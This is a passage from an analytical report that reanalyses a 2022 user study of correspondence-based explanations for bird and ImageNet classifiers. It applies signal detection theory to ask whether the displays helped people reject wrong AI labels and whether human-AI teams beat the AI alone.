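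ImageNet also has classes that many people don't know well. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the photos that users judged correctly at most a quarter of the time by type. Carnivores were by far the largest group, with 352 of about 1,130 cases, and most of the carnivore classes were dog breeds. Telling a beagle from a Walker hound takes specialist knowledge, as does telling two gull species apart. The boxes may help with dog breeds and not with the rest of ImageNet, but the paper doesn't report their effect for dogs separately.

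Some of the "errors" in the ImageNet test are also debatable. The appendix shows a laptop that the AI labelled "notebook", a cup that it labelled "coffee mug" and a library that it labelled "bookshop". Everyone who saw these labels accepted them, and each acceptance counted as a mistake. No display can help with such photos, since users would have to guess which of two reasonable words the dataset uses. Such photos make the correct rejection rate on ImageNet misleadingly low.

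### Which users caught the most errors?

Nguyen and colleagues claim in their abstract that correspondence explanations help users reject the AI's wrong decisions better "than all other tested methods". On CUB, this is true of the group averages. CHM-Corr users rejected 53.45% of wrong labels and EMD-Corr users 50.34%, while users without an explanation rejected 41.22% and kNN users 33.22%.

The abstract's claim that correspondences help users reject wrong labels is false on ImageNet. Users without an explanation (the ResNet-50 group) rejected 70.28% of wrong labels, compared with 63.14% for EMD-Corr users and 59.82% for CHM-Corr users. The body of the paper makes the claim only in its section on birds, and its section on ImageNet reports that ResNet-50 users were substantially better at detecting errors than the other groups.

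On the same CUB photos, adding boxes raised the rate at which users rejected wrong labels by about 15 percentage points for both EMD and CHM. On ImageNet, the same comparison showed a gain of 3.3 points for EMD and 1.2 points for CHM. Accuracy on CUB rose by only four points because users with boxes also rejected seven or eight more of every 100 correct labels.

### Confidence scores and the ResNet-50 comparison

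Confidence scores complicate the comparison with ResNet-50 on CUB. ResNet-50's score was 75% or more in 354 of the 900 trials where it mislabelled a bird (39%), compared with 53 of 885 for CHM-Corr (6%). People are less likely to reject a label when they see a high score, so ResNet-50's errors were harder to catch.

Nguyen and colleagues break down the results by confidence. The table shows the share of wrong bird labels that users rejected at each level.

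| Display | Score below 35% | Score 35% to 75% | Score 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 75.00 | 48.90 | 23.65 |
| kNN | 52.03 | 31.70 | 12.70 |
| EMD-NN, boxes hidden | 55.29 | 32.93 | 17.08 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 74.10 | 47.49 | 24.60 |
| CHM-NN, boxes hidden | 57.54 | 37.14 | 5.00 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 76.73 | 50.89 | 16.22 |

At similar confidence levels, users with boxes rejected about the same share of wrong labels as users with no explanation. If ResNet-50 had shown low, medium and high confidence scores as often as CHM-Corr did, and its users had kept the rejection rates in the table, they would have rejected about 52% of wrong labels instead of 41% (own arithmetic). That is within about a point of the CHM-Corr group's rate, so the difference in scores could explain nearly all of the 12-point gap between the two groups.

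The groups that saw plain examples rejected far fewer wrong labels at every level. Unmarked photos of similar-looking birds may have made people too ready to accept the AI's label, and the boxes may have undone this effect without helping people more than no explanation would. If so, the result is less impressive than the one in the abstract, but still useful to a designer who has already decided to show examples.

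This reading has weaknesses. A score of 60% means something different for ResNet-50 than for CHM-Corr, so the errors behind the two scores may not be equally hard to spot. The three confidence bands are also wide. For every display except ResNet-50, the top band contains only 53 to 71 trials, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. The calculation also covers only wrong labels. When the label was right and had a middling score, CHM-Corr users correctly accepted it 78% of the time, compared with 64% for users without an explanation.

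The comparison between hidden and visible boxes doesn't have this problem, because both groups saw scores from the same classifier. Showing the boxes raised the rejection rate at all three levels for both EMD and CHM.

On ImageNet, users who saw ResNet-50's labels without an explanation caught the most errors, and differences in the classifiers' confidence cannot explain this. ResNet-50 gave a confidence score of 75% or more to 17% of the wrong labels its users judged, almost the same as the 18% for CHM-Corr. At every confidence level, ResNet-50 users rejected more wrong labels than CHM-Corr users did.

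### Why did boxes make people reject more bird labels?

Nguyen and colleagues propose several causes, one of which is how the example photos are chosen. kNN always picks the photos that most resemble the input as a whole, so even a wrong label comes with photos that look convincingly similar. Re-ranking by parts may bring in photos with more varied poses and backgrounds, which could give users more reasons to doubt a wrong label.

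To check this, the team used two standard metrics to measure how much the five example photos for an input differ from each other. LPIPS compares images through the internal features of a neural network, and a higher value means more variety. MS-SSIM compares visible structure at several scales, and a lower value means more variety.

| Examples chosen by | Average LPIPS | Average MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
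| kNN | 0.712 | 0.140 |
| EMD-Corr | 0.768 | 0.122 |
| CHM-Corr | 0.764 | 0.102 |

The re-ranked photos are more varied on both measures. But the team calculated the measures only for inputs where every kNN user was wrong and every CHM-Corr user was right. This leaves out all the cases where people accepted a wrong label despite varied examples, or rejected one despite similar examples. To find out whether variety leads people to reject errors, the team would have to measure it for all the wrong predictions and compare it with users' answers.

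The hidden-box groups provide a better test of whether variety helps, and their results suggest it helps little. EMD-NN and CHM-NN users saw the more varied photos but rejected only 35.37% and 38.78% of wrong bird labels, compared with 33.22% for kNN users. Showing the boxes added about 15 points in each case, although the photos stayed the same, so variety cannot explain the effect of the boxes. Variety could explain the small difference between kNN and the hidden-box groups, but so could the fact that the groups judged different predictions.

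The boxes might still be more useful when the examples vary, since five sets of boxes on nearly identical examples may add little beyond the first. The study couldn't test this because no group saw kNN's own examples with boxes.

The team also proposes that users lost confidence in the AI when they saw boxes on background or on uninformative parts of the photo. In the phoebe example described earlier, the paper points to such boxes in two of the five example photos. A user who sees that the AI has matched one patch of foliage to another may reasonably wonder whether it has recognised the bird.

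This proposal fits the hidden-box comparison, because users can only react to a background match if they can see it. It also fits the extra rejections of correct labels, since a classifier can match foliage even when its label is correct. But the paper does not test the proposal directly, and another explanation fits the main result equally well. The boxes may have made people look more closely, comparing wing with wing and noticing a difference they would otherwise have missed.

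If people reject labels because the boxes look odd, a classifier that kept its boxes on the bird might lose the benefit, but it should help more if people reject labels because they compare the parts more carefully. Other researchers could count the boxes that fall outside the bird, using CUB's body-part labels and the test trials that Nguyen and colleagues have shared. They could then compare these counts with the users' answers to see whether people reject more labels when more boxes miss the bird, and whether this is true for both right and wrong labels.

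### Reference photos and the entry test

Before each trial, all users, including those in the "no explanation" group, saw six reference photos for a bird or three for an everyday object. ResNet-50 users could therefore compare the input with typical birds of the named species, but only from memory, because the photos were on the previous screen.

The study thus measures what similar photos and boxes add for people who have already seen reference photos, not for people who see only a species name. Without the reference photos, the ResNet-50 group would have had little besides the confidence score to help them judge the AI's answer. If a product shows users only a label, adding example photos, with or without boxes, might help them more than these results suggest.

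The entry test also limits the results. It consisted of ten trials for ImageNet, five with wrong labels, and five for CUB, two with wrong labels. The researchers hand-picked cases they thought had a clear answer, such as a correctly labelled Painted Bunting. Anyone who made a single mistake could not continue and received no pay.

Someone who accepted every label would fail either test, and someone who guessed would pass the ImageNet test about once in 1,000 attempts and the CUB test once in 32 (own arithmetic). The tests therefore removed most careless participants, whose answers would have added noise to the comparison of displays. But the people who remained had just shown that they were paying attention and could reject a clearly wrong label. Ordinary users of an image classifier include people who would have failed, so as a group they may accept more wrong labels than these participants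 did.

The entry test may also have affected the comparison between displays. It used the same kind of explanation as the main test, so EMD-Corr users saw boxes in both. If boxes make the clear cases easier, more people will pass with boxes than without, and the group with boxes will include some weaker participants. If boxes confuse people, the opposite will happen. Either way, the groups could differ in ability before the main test, even if the team had assigned people to displays at random. The published results cover only people who passed. Comparing failure rates across displays would show how serious this problem is.

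## Do correspondences make users more discerning, or only readier to say no?

In the 2022 correspondence study, showing the boxes led people to reject about 15 more of every 100 wrong bird labels, but also seven or eight more of every 100 correct ones. On CUB, users with boxes were about as good at telling wrong labels from right ones as users who saw the same photos without boxes. These figures suggest that the boxes made people more suspicious of every label rather than helping them see which labels were wrong.

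### Measuring discernment and readiness separately

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Suppose we could score how wrong each label looks to the user. Wrong labels tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong labels look convincing and some right ones look odd. The user rejects every label that scores above some cut-off.

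Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average wrong label and the average right label, measured in standard deviations. A user with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong labels from right ones. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A user with a positive criterion is reluctant to reject labels, and rejects them more readily as the criterion falls.

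If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the two measures follow from the correct rejection rate *c* and the false rejection rate *f*:

d′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the same formulas in terms of hits and false alarms. Here, a hit means rejecting a wrong label and a false alarm means rejecting a right one.

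The invented user from the start of this report rejected 40% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.59 and a criterion of 0.55. If that user moved to a neutral criterion of 0 without becoming any more discerning, their correct rejection rate would rise by 22 points to 62%, and they would also reject 38% of right labels.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using this theory to study how people detect an AI's errors. Both measures matter for that purpose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A user who doubts a label but accepts it anyway has not acted on the difference.

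### Working out the false rejection rates

The 2022 paper reports each group's average accuracy, and its appendix reports the share of all labels each group rejected. When exactly half the labels are wrong, these two numbers determine both rejection rates. Call the share of all labels rejected *R* and the accuracy *A*. Then

*R* = (*c* + *f*) / 2

*A* = 50% + (*c* − *f*) / 2

Adding and subtracting these gives

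*c* = *R* + *A* − 50%

*f* = *R* − *A* + 50%

CHM-Corr users rejected 33.73% of all bird labels and were 69.72% accurate. Their correct rejection rate is therefore 33.73 + 69.72 − 50 = 53.45%, and their false rejection rate is 33.73 − 69.72 + 50 = 14.01%. The *z*-scores for these rates are 0.087 and −1.080, respectively, so d′ is 0.087 + 1.080 = 1.17 and the criterion is (1.080 − 0.087) / 2 = 0.50.

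The appendix also charts users' accuracy separately for wrong and right labels, which lets us check the method. CHM-Corr users were 53.45% accurate on wrong labels and kNN users 33.22%, exactly as calculated. CHM-Corr users were 85.99% accurate on right labels, which again gives a false rejection rate of 14.01%. The charted and calculated figures agree to within 0.01 points for all six bird groups. On ImageNet, where the split between wrong and right labels was not perfectly even, the calculated figures are off by up to 0.8 points.

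### The results for birds

The correct rejection rates in this table come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the other columns are own arithmetic from their figures.

| Display | Correct rejection rate (%) | False rejection rate (%) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 33.2 | 3.7 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 41.2 | 10.2 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| EMD-NN, boxes hidden | 35.4 | 7.1 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
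| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 50.3 | 15.1 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| CHM-NN, boxes hidden | 38.8 | 7.3 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 53.5 | 14.0 | 1.17 | 0.50 |

Showing the boxes lowered the criterion by about 0.4 with both matching methods. Sensitivity (d′) stayed at 1.17 for CHM and fell from 1.09 to 1.04 for EMD.

The boxes still raised accuracy by about four points, but a greater readiness to reject labels is enough to explain the whole improvement. Half the labels in the test were wrong, so a neutral criterion of 0 gives the best score, which is 72.0% for someone with a d′ of 1.17. CHM-NN users were too reluctant to reject labels and scored 65.7%. Users who saw the boxes were closer to neutral and scored 69.7%.

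The kNN group had the highest d′ despite catching the fewest errors. Its users seldom said "no", but about 90% of the labels they rejected were wrong, compared with 79% for CHM-Corr users (my calculations). Nguyen and colleagues call kNN explanations poorly calibrated for trust because users accepted so many wrong labels. Those acceptances reflect the users' reluctance to say "no" and don't show that they were less discerning. However, kNN users judged different photos and saw different confidence scores, so the display may not be the reason for their higher d′.

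These estimates are imprecise. If every judgement were independent, I calculate that the 95% interval for the change in d′ would run from −0.2 to 0.2 for CHM and from −0.25 to 0.15 for EMD. The true intervals are probably wider, because answers from the same person are related. A gain of 0.2 would raise the best possible score from 72% to about 75% on a test where half of the AI's classifications are wrong, so the study does not rule out a modest improvement in discernment.

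By my calculations, two further comparisons, both on ImageNet, also show no improvement in d′. For EMD, d′ was 1.87 without boxes and 1.86 with them. For CHM, it was 1.97 without boxes and 1.86 with them. The criterion fell by less than 0.1 in each case.

The confidence score can itself help users spot errors, so the second comparison covers only bird labels with scores between 35% and 75%, where the score gives less guidance. In this range, d′ was lower with boxes than without them (0.78 versus 0.90 for CHM, and 0.56 versus 0.96 for EMD). Each group made only about 280 to 340 judgements of correct labels in this range, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

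A later sample of CHM-Corr users behaved much like the first. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, recruited 18 people, most of them graduate students in machine learning. In 560 judgements of bird labels with the standard CHM-Corr display, participants rejected 60.1% of wrong labels and 14.8% of right ones, for a d′ of 1.30 (own calculation). No group saw the photos without boxes, so the study doesn't show how the boxes affected these rates. The results suggest that a false rejection rate of around 14% is not limited to online crowdworkers.

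### Similar results with other kinds of AI advice

Other studies have found that people are poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about fake videos. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

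Those two rates imply a d′ of about 0.43 (own arithmetic). This isn't comparable with the 1.17 for birds, because the 0.43 leaves out the cases where the person already agreed with the AI. In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations, which came in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected either discernment or readiness to take advice.

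Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the opposite shift from the one boxes produced. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from each source. When these agreed, people followed the advice more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions matched. Seeing a disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

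In the same experiment, written explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, and their accuracy rose. When an AI is right 75% of the time, people can score higher by agreeing with it more often. In the bird test, where half the labels were wrong, people could score higher by rejecting more labels than they otherwise would. A display can therefore raise accuracy without making anyone more discerning, if it makes people agree more in the first kind of test or reject more in the second.

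### What happens when most labels are right?

CHM-Corr mislabelled 16.7% of the CUB test photos, compared with 50% of the photos in the user study. The next table shows my calculation of what would happen with 1,000 ordinary test photos if people rejected labels at the same rates as in the study. Of these photos, 167 would have wrong labels and 833 would have right ones.

| User | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Accuracy (%) |
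|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Sees examples, boxes hidden | 65 | 61 | 83.7 |
| Sees examples, boxes shown | 89 | 117 | 80.5 |

The boxes would help users catch 24 more errors but also make them reject 56 more correct labels. Accepting every label would be more accurate than judging with boxes and only slightly less accurate than judging without them. For EMD-Corr, accepting everything gives 85.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for users with hidden boxes and 79.7% for users with visible ones.

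Boxes raise accuracy only when the additional errors caught outnumber the additional correct labels rejected. If *e* is the AI's error rate, and Δ*c* and Δ*f* are the increases in the correct and false rejection rates, the two are equal when

*e* × Δ*c* = (1 − *e*) × Δ*f*, so *e* = Δ*f* / (Δ*c* + Δ*f*)

This is about 31% for CHM (6.7 / (14.7 + 6.7)) and about 35% for EMD. An AI can easily be wrong this often on unfamiliar material. For example, CHM-Corr mislabelled 46% of the same birds when it used features learned from ImageNet instead of wildlife photos. People would also see a higher share of errors if the AI decided the cases it was confident about and passed only the rest to them.

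It is also possible to work out how readily users ought to reject labels. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how the best cut-off depends on how common the signal is, how well the observer can detect it, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is

ln[(1 − *e*) / *e*] / d′

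With 16.7% errors and a d′ of 1.17, the best criterion is about 1.38. A user with this criterion would reject only 21% of wrong labels and 2.5% of right ones, and would be 84.8% accurate, only about 1.5 percentage points better than the AI. The boxes moved people's criterion further from this value, from 0.87 to 0.50. To do much better at this error rate, users would need a display that helps them tell wrong labels from right ones.

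### When a missed error is worse than a false alarm

Accuracy counts rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one as equal mistakes, but in many settings they aren't equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but if she acts on a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

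Suppose a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false rejection. At the AI's ordinary error rate, boxes are worth showing when

*k* > [(1 − *e*) × Δ*f*] / [*e* × Δ*c*]

The threshold is (0.833 × 6.7) / (0.167 × 14.7), or about 2.3, for CHM and about 3.0 for EMD. Many safety-critical uses would pass both thresholds, so making users readier to reject labels can help even if they become no more discerning.

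If a missed error is more than about nine times as bad as a false rejection, rejecting every label and having an expert examine every photo is better than showing boxes (own arithmetic). For CHM, boxes are therefore the best choice when a missed error is between about 2.3 and 9 times as bad. This calculation assumes that every false rejection does the same harm, but the harm could increase if the experts who handle rejected photos become overloaded.

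A warning that the AI often confuses similar species might make people as cautious as boxes do, without the roughly seven seconds of extra computation that boxes need per bird photo. The 2022 study didn't test such warnings.

### Would people behave the same way if errors were rare?

The figures for ordinary photos assume that people reject labels at the same rates however common errors are. Research on visual search gives good reason to doubt this, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that first showed it, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists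 and airport security officers are also susceptible.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (standardised difference in criterion 1.80), but their sensitivity didn't change significantly (0.13). If the same is true of AI labels, users would become more reluctant to reject labels when wrong ones are rare, both with and without boxes. The d′ values from the 2022 study should therefore apply to ordinary use better than its rejection rates do.

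This could change the conclusion about boxes. The table shows projected accuracy on ordinary CUB photos if the criterion rose by the same amount for CHM-NN and CHM-Corr users while d′ stayed at 1.17 (calculated for this report).

| Rise in criterion | Boxes hidden (%) | Boxes shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| 1.0 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

A rise of 0.5 nearly removes the disadvantage of boxes, and a rise of 1.0 turns it into a small advantage, because users without boxes would then be too reluctant to reject anything. The standardised difference of 1.80 doesn't show which row is more realistic, because it expresses the shift relative to how much people vary rather than in units of the criterion.

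The shift might also be small in this task. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few exceeded 10%, whereas CHM-Corr mislabels about 17% of CUB photos. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

Feedback also affected the shift, which was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. An experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, which resembles comparing a bird with example photos, found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback. In some categorisation tasks without feedback, people instead became readier to report the rare category. Someone who uses a bird classifier on their own photos may never learn which labels were wrong. If such users became readier to reject labels as errors became rarer, boxes would harm accuracy even more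 than the first row suggests.

### What the group averages could hide

The d′ values above come from rejection rates averaged over about 60 people, and averaging can make a group look less discerning than its members are. For example, two users could each have a d′ of 2. One is reluctant to say "no" and rejects 50% of wrong labels and 2% of right ones. The other says it readily and rejects 98% of wrong labels and 50% of right ones. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3.

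If boxes made some people much readier to say no and left others unaffected, the group's d′ could stay the same even if individuals had become more discerning. Accuracy varied slightly more from person to person with boxes than without, but this could reflect differences in either discernment or readiness to say no.

The assumption that the two bell curves have the same width may also be wrong. Wrong labels could easily vary more than right ones, since some confuse two nearly identical gulls and others are obvious mistakes. If the curve for wrong labels were 25% wider, a change in readiness alone would have raised the correct rejection rate for CHM from 38.8% to only 50.5% (own arithmetic). The observed rate was 53.5%, so the other three points would be a gain in discernment. If the curve for wrong labels were narrower, the boxes would instead appear to have made people less discerning.

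*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative measure, A′, which doesn't rely on bell curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. On the bird data, the boxes raised A′ from 0.79 to 0.80 for CHM and left it at 0.78 for EMD (own arithmetic). This agrees with the d′ results, but calculating A′ also requires inferring a whole pattern of behaviour from one pair of rates.

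Each user's answers would help settle the matter, although calculating a separate d′ for each user would not work well. Each person judged about 15 right labels. At the kNN group's average false rejection rate of 3.7%, more than half of its users would never reject a right label, and *z*(0%) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues replace 0% with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of trials, or 1/30 here, so the d′ of more than half the group would depend on this substitution.

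A better analysis would fit one statistical model to all the answers and estimate separately how discerning each user is, how readily they reject labels and how hard each photo is. This could show whether the extra rejections came from a few very suspicious people or from a small change in everyone. To check the widths of the bell curves, researchers would also need to ask users how sure they were of each answer. They could then see how the two rejection rates change together as the cut-off moves, instead of relying on a single pair of rates per group.

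## Does the human-AI team beat the AI alone?

In the results so far, a person judged every label. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated that if people judged only the labels the AI was unsure about, the human-AI team would be 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the AI alone. On birds, they estimated almost no difference on average. The most accurate team on both datasets used ResNet-50, whose users saw no explanation.

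### Splitting the photos by confidence

The AI's label stands if its confidence reaches a threshold, *T*, and users accept or reject the rest. The team's accuracy is the average of the AI's accuracy and the users', weighted by how many photos each handles. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the study used a threshold of 0.45. The AI handled 88.50% of the photos and was right on 89.15% of them, and users judged the rest correctly 84.62% of the time:

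0.8850 × 89.15 + 0.1150 × 84.62 = 78.90 + 9.73 = 88.63%

Nguyen and colleagues simulated this team using answers from people who had judged labels at every confidence level. They kept only the answers given when the score was below *T*, which left 455 judgements in this example.

They chose *T* by testing values in steps of 0.05 on 2,000 ImageNet photos and 1,000 bird photos and, according to their appendix, keeping the value at which the AI alone was most accurate. That value isn't necessarily the best for a team. With a threshold of 0.65, the ResNet-50 team's estimated accuracy on ImageNet rises to 90.35%, but users have to judge 23% of the photos instead of 12%.

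### An AI that rejects its own doubtful labels

ResNet-50 labelled about 83% of the ImageNet photos correctly, but the study gives its accuracy alone as 86.11%. The second figure measures how often the AI is right to accept or reject its own label, which it accepts when its confidence reaches *T* and rejects otherwise. This figure can be higher because rejecting a wrong label counts as a correct answer, as it does for a user.

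Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 1,000 ImageNet photos (counts calculated here from the published rates). It labels 885 with high confidence, and 789 of those labels are right. Of the 115 low-confidence labels, about 42 are right and 73 are wrong. Accepting all 885 and rejecting all 115 gives 789 + 73 = 862 correct decisions. Users who review the 115 can beat that only if they accept more right labels than wrong ones.

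Neither the AI nor the user suggests another label after a rejection, so the team can't label more photos correctly than the classifier does. The team's 88.63% is the share of its yes-or-no verdicts that are correct. A designer benefits because the team accepts fewer wrong labels.

The table compares the AI alone with the team for each classifier, in percent. The gains are in percentage points.

| | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
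|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AI alone | 86.11 | 85.95 | 85.91 | 85.36 |
| ImageNet, team | 88.63 | 87.24 | 88.02 | 87.89 |
| ImageNet, gain | +2.52 | +1.29 | +2.11 | +2.53 |
| CUB, AI alone | 87.38 | 87.40 | 86.88 | 85.48 |
| CUB, team | 87.45 | 86.66 | 86.86 | 86.25 |
| CUB, gain | +0.07 | −0.74 | −0.02 | +0.77 |

Nguyen and colleagues write that human-AI teams "consistently outperform the AIs alone". This is true for all four classifiers on ImageNet but only two of the four on CUB, where the average gain is 0.02 points. In the same paragraph, they more accurately call the benefit on CUB "negligible".

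ResNet-50's gain of 0.07 points on CUB is smaller than the sampling error, which would be about 0.4 points either way even if all 329 judgements behind the gain were independent (own arithmetic). Its sign also depends on which photos are used. The study measured the AI alone on the photos left over after choosing *T*, but the shares in its team formula match the whole test set. Using the whole set for both changes ResNet-50's gain to −0.17 points and CHM-Corr's to +0.54 (own arithmetic).

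CHM-Corr gained the most on CUB, but its human-AI team was still the least accurate of the four. ResNet-50 or kNN could reach about 87.4% accuracy without any user input.

### What the boxes add to a team

The published tables also cover users who saw the same example photos without the boxes. At the thresholds the study chose, boxes raised the team's accuracy on birds from 84.91% to 86.25% for CHM and from 85.69% to 86.86% for EMD. Without boxes, both teams would have been less accurate than the AI alone, but with them the CHM team beat the AI and the EMD team matched it. On ImageNet, boxes changed team accuracy by only −0.16 points for CHM and +0.22 for EMD.

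These differences are small partly because users handle so few photos. When people judge 13% of the birds, improving their accuracy by ten points raises the team's by only 1.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the benefits of explanations "average out" in this arrangement. But the boxes do help the bird teams a little, though not enough to make up for starting with a less accurate classifier.

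### Why users add so little on birds

Some of ResNet-50's low-confidence labels on ImageNet were easy to reject. It labelled a police van "bobsled" with 13% confidence and a stretcher "chain saw" with 31%, and everyone who saw these labels rejected them. But three of the four people who saw a radio labelled "CD player" accepted the label.

Some doubtful bird labels were just as absurd, such as a Scissor-tailed Flycatcher labelled as a Caspian Tern, which all four users rejected. Others required users to tell an American Crow from a Fish Crow, and two of the three who saw this pair got it wrong. When confidence was below the bird threshold of 0.55, users working with ResNet-50 judged 59.27% of labels correctly. About 61% of such labels in the full test set are wrong, so an AI that rejected them all would be right about 61% of the time (own arithmetic).

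Users also see only a minority of the AI's errors. In 1,000 bird photos, ResNet-50 makes about 142 errors, and users don't see the 94 that have a confidence of 0.55 or more. If users correctly judged every label they saw, accuracy would rise only to 90.6%, about three points above the AI alone (own arithmetic). On ImageNet, perfect judgment would add about four points, and the human-AI team is estimated to achieve more than half of that gain.

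### Users judged a different mix of labels

The estimate has a more serious problem because half the AI's labels in the test sample were wrong. Below the ImageNet threshold of 0.45, ResNet-50's label was right in only 47 of 455 trials (10%), compared with about 37% of such photos in the full set (own arithmetic). For birds, the label was right in 31 of 329 trials (9%), compared with about 39% in the full set.

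The formula takes the AI's share and accuracy from the full set but users' accuracy from this artificial mix. The extra wrong labels make users, and therefore the team, look too accurate if users are better at rejecting wrong labels than at accepting right ones, and not accurate enough if they are worse at it.

In the trials, a user who always said "no" would have been right about 90% of the time on ImageNet and 91% on birds, both higher than the users' actual scores. Any advantage for the team therefore depends on how well users would do if more of the doubtful labels were right.

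To correct the estimate, we can apply the earlier accuracy formula, (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *c*, to the doubtful labels alone. The correct rejection rate *c* and the false rejection rate *f* should come from the user study. The share of doubtful labels that are wrong, *e*, should come from the full set, where it is 0.63 for ImageNet and 0.61 for birds. The published threshold tables give users' overall accuracy but not *c* and *f*, and many combinations of the two would give the same accuracy.

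On ImageNet, users answered correctly in 385 of the 455 trials, which gives the published accuracy of 84.62%. The AI's label was right in 47 trials and wrong in 408. If users accepted all the right labels, they must have rejected 338 of the wrong ones, and their corrected accuracy would be 89%. If they accepted none of the right labels, they must have rejected 385 of the wrong ones, and it would be 60%. The published figure is too low if users accepted more than 84.62% of the right labels and too high if they accepted fewer.

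The appendix gives acceptance rates for wider confidence bands, but they don't settle the question. Users of ResNet-50 accepted 75% of correct ImageNet labels with a confidence score below 35%, and 88% of those with a score from 35% to 75%. Their acceptance rate for all correct labels scoring below 45% could therefore be above or below 84.62%.

We can still make a rough correction by assuming that the rate for the wider band also holds for the part of it below *T*. The table shows our calculation of what users would then do with 100 doubtful ResNet-50 labels from the full set.

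| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 37 | 39 |
| Right labels that users accept | 30 | 25 |
| Wrong labels that users accept | 10 | 25 |
| Correct answers from users | 84 | 61 |
| Correct answers from rejecting everything | 63 | 61 |

On ImageNet, users accept three correct AI labels for every wrong one, while on birds they accept equal numbers of each. The corrected accuracy of the human-AI team is 88.5% on ImageNet and 87.6% on birds, both close to the published figures.

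The ImageNet advantage doesn't depend much on this assumption. The team would beat the AI alone if users accepted more than about 12% of the doubtful labels that were correct (own calculation), and the published rates are far higher. The bird result is much less certain, because users would have to accept about 66% of the correct labels to match automatic rejection. They accepted 64% of those with scores from 35% to 75%, and the rate may be lower near 35%, where the scores look less convincing.

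The mix of labels also inflates the apparent benefit of the boxes. Boxes make people reject more labels, both correct and wrong, which helps most when nearly all the labels are wrong. If boxes changed the rejection rates for doubtful labels as much as they did for bird labels overall, they would add about 0.8 percentage points to the CHM team's accuracy and 0.6 to the EMD team's. The published tables imply gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points (own arithmetic).

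### Is the team better than people alone?

Nguyen and colleagues say that their teams also outperform humans alone, and that the AI alone is consistently more accurate than users who decide every case. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they compare the AI's accuracy of 86.11% with the users' 81.56%. But half the labels were wrong in the users' trials, compared with about 17% for the photos used to score the AI.

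The comparison changes when accuracy is calculated for the same mix of right and wrong labels. ResNet-50's users accepted 92.06% of right ImageNet labels and rejected 70.28% of wrong ones. If 17% of labels are wrong, these rates give an accuracy of about 88.4%, which is higher than the AI alone and almost as high as the team. By the same calculation, which is this report's own, users are also more accurate than the AI alone for the other three classifiers. This assumes that people would keep the same rejection rates when errors are rarer, which they may not. If they did, the main advantage of a ResNet-50 team on ImageNet would be that users have to check only 12% of the labels.

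The claim that the AI alone is more accurate holds up for birds. On the ordinary mix, ResNet-50's users would score about 83% and the AI alone 87%. Users saw the AI's confidence score throughout and could have made better use of it. On the half-wrong bird trials, rejecting every label with a score below 90% and accepting the rest would have been right 81% of the time, while users were right 65.5% of the time (own arithmetic). That cut-off looks good partly because it was picked after seeing the results.

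None of these comparisons includes people working without the AI. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in a way that requires this baseline. The 2022 study didn't measure it, but its abstract reports complementary accuracy on ImageNet and CUB "for the first time".

This gap probably matters little for birds, since few lay people could choose correctly among 200 species without help. It matters more for ImageNet, where people recognise many of the objects. To measure unaided accuracy there, researchers would have to decide how people should choose among 1,000 categories and how to score sensible answers that differ from the dataset's label.

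### Teams in other studies

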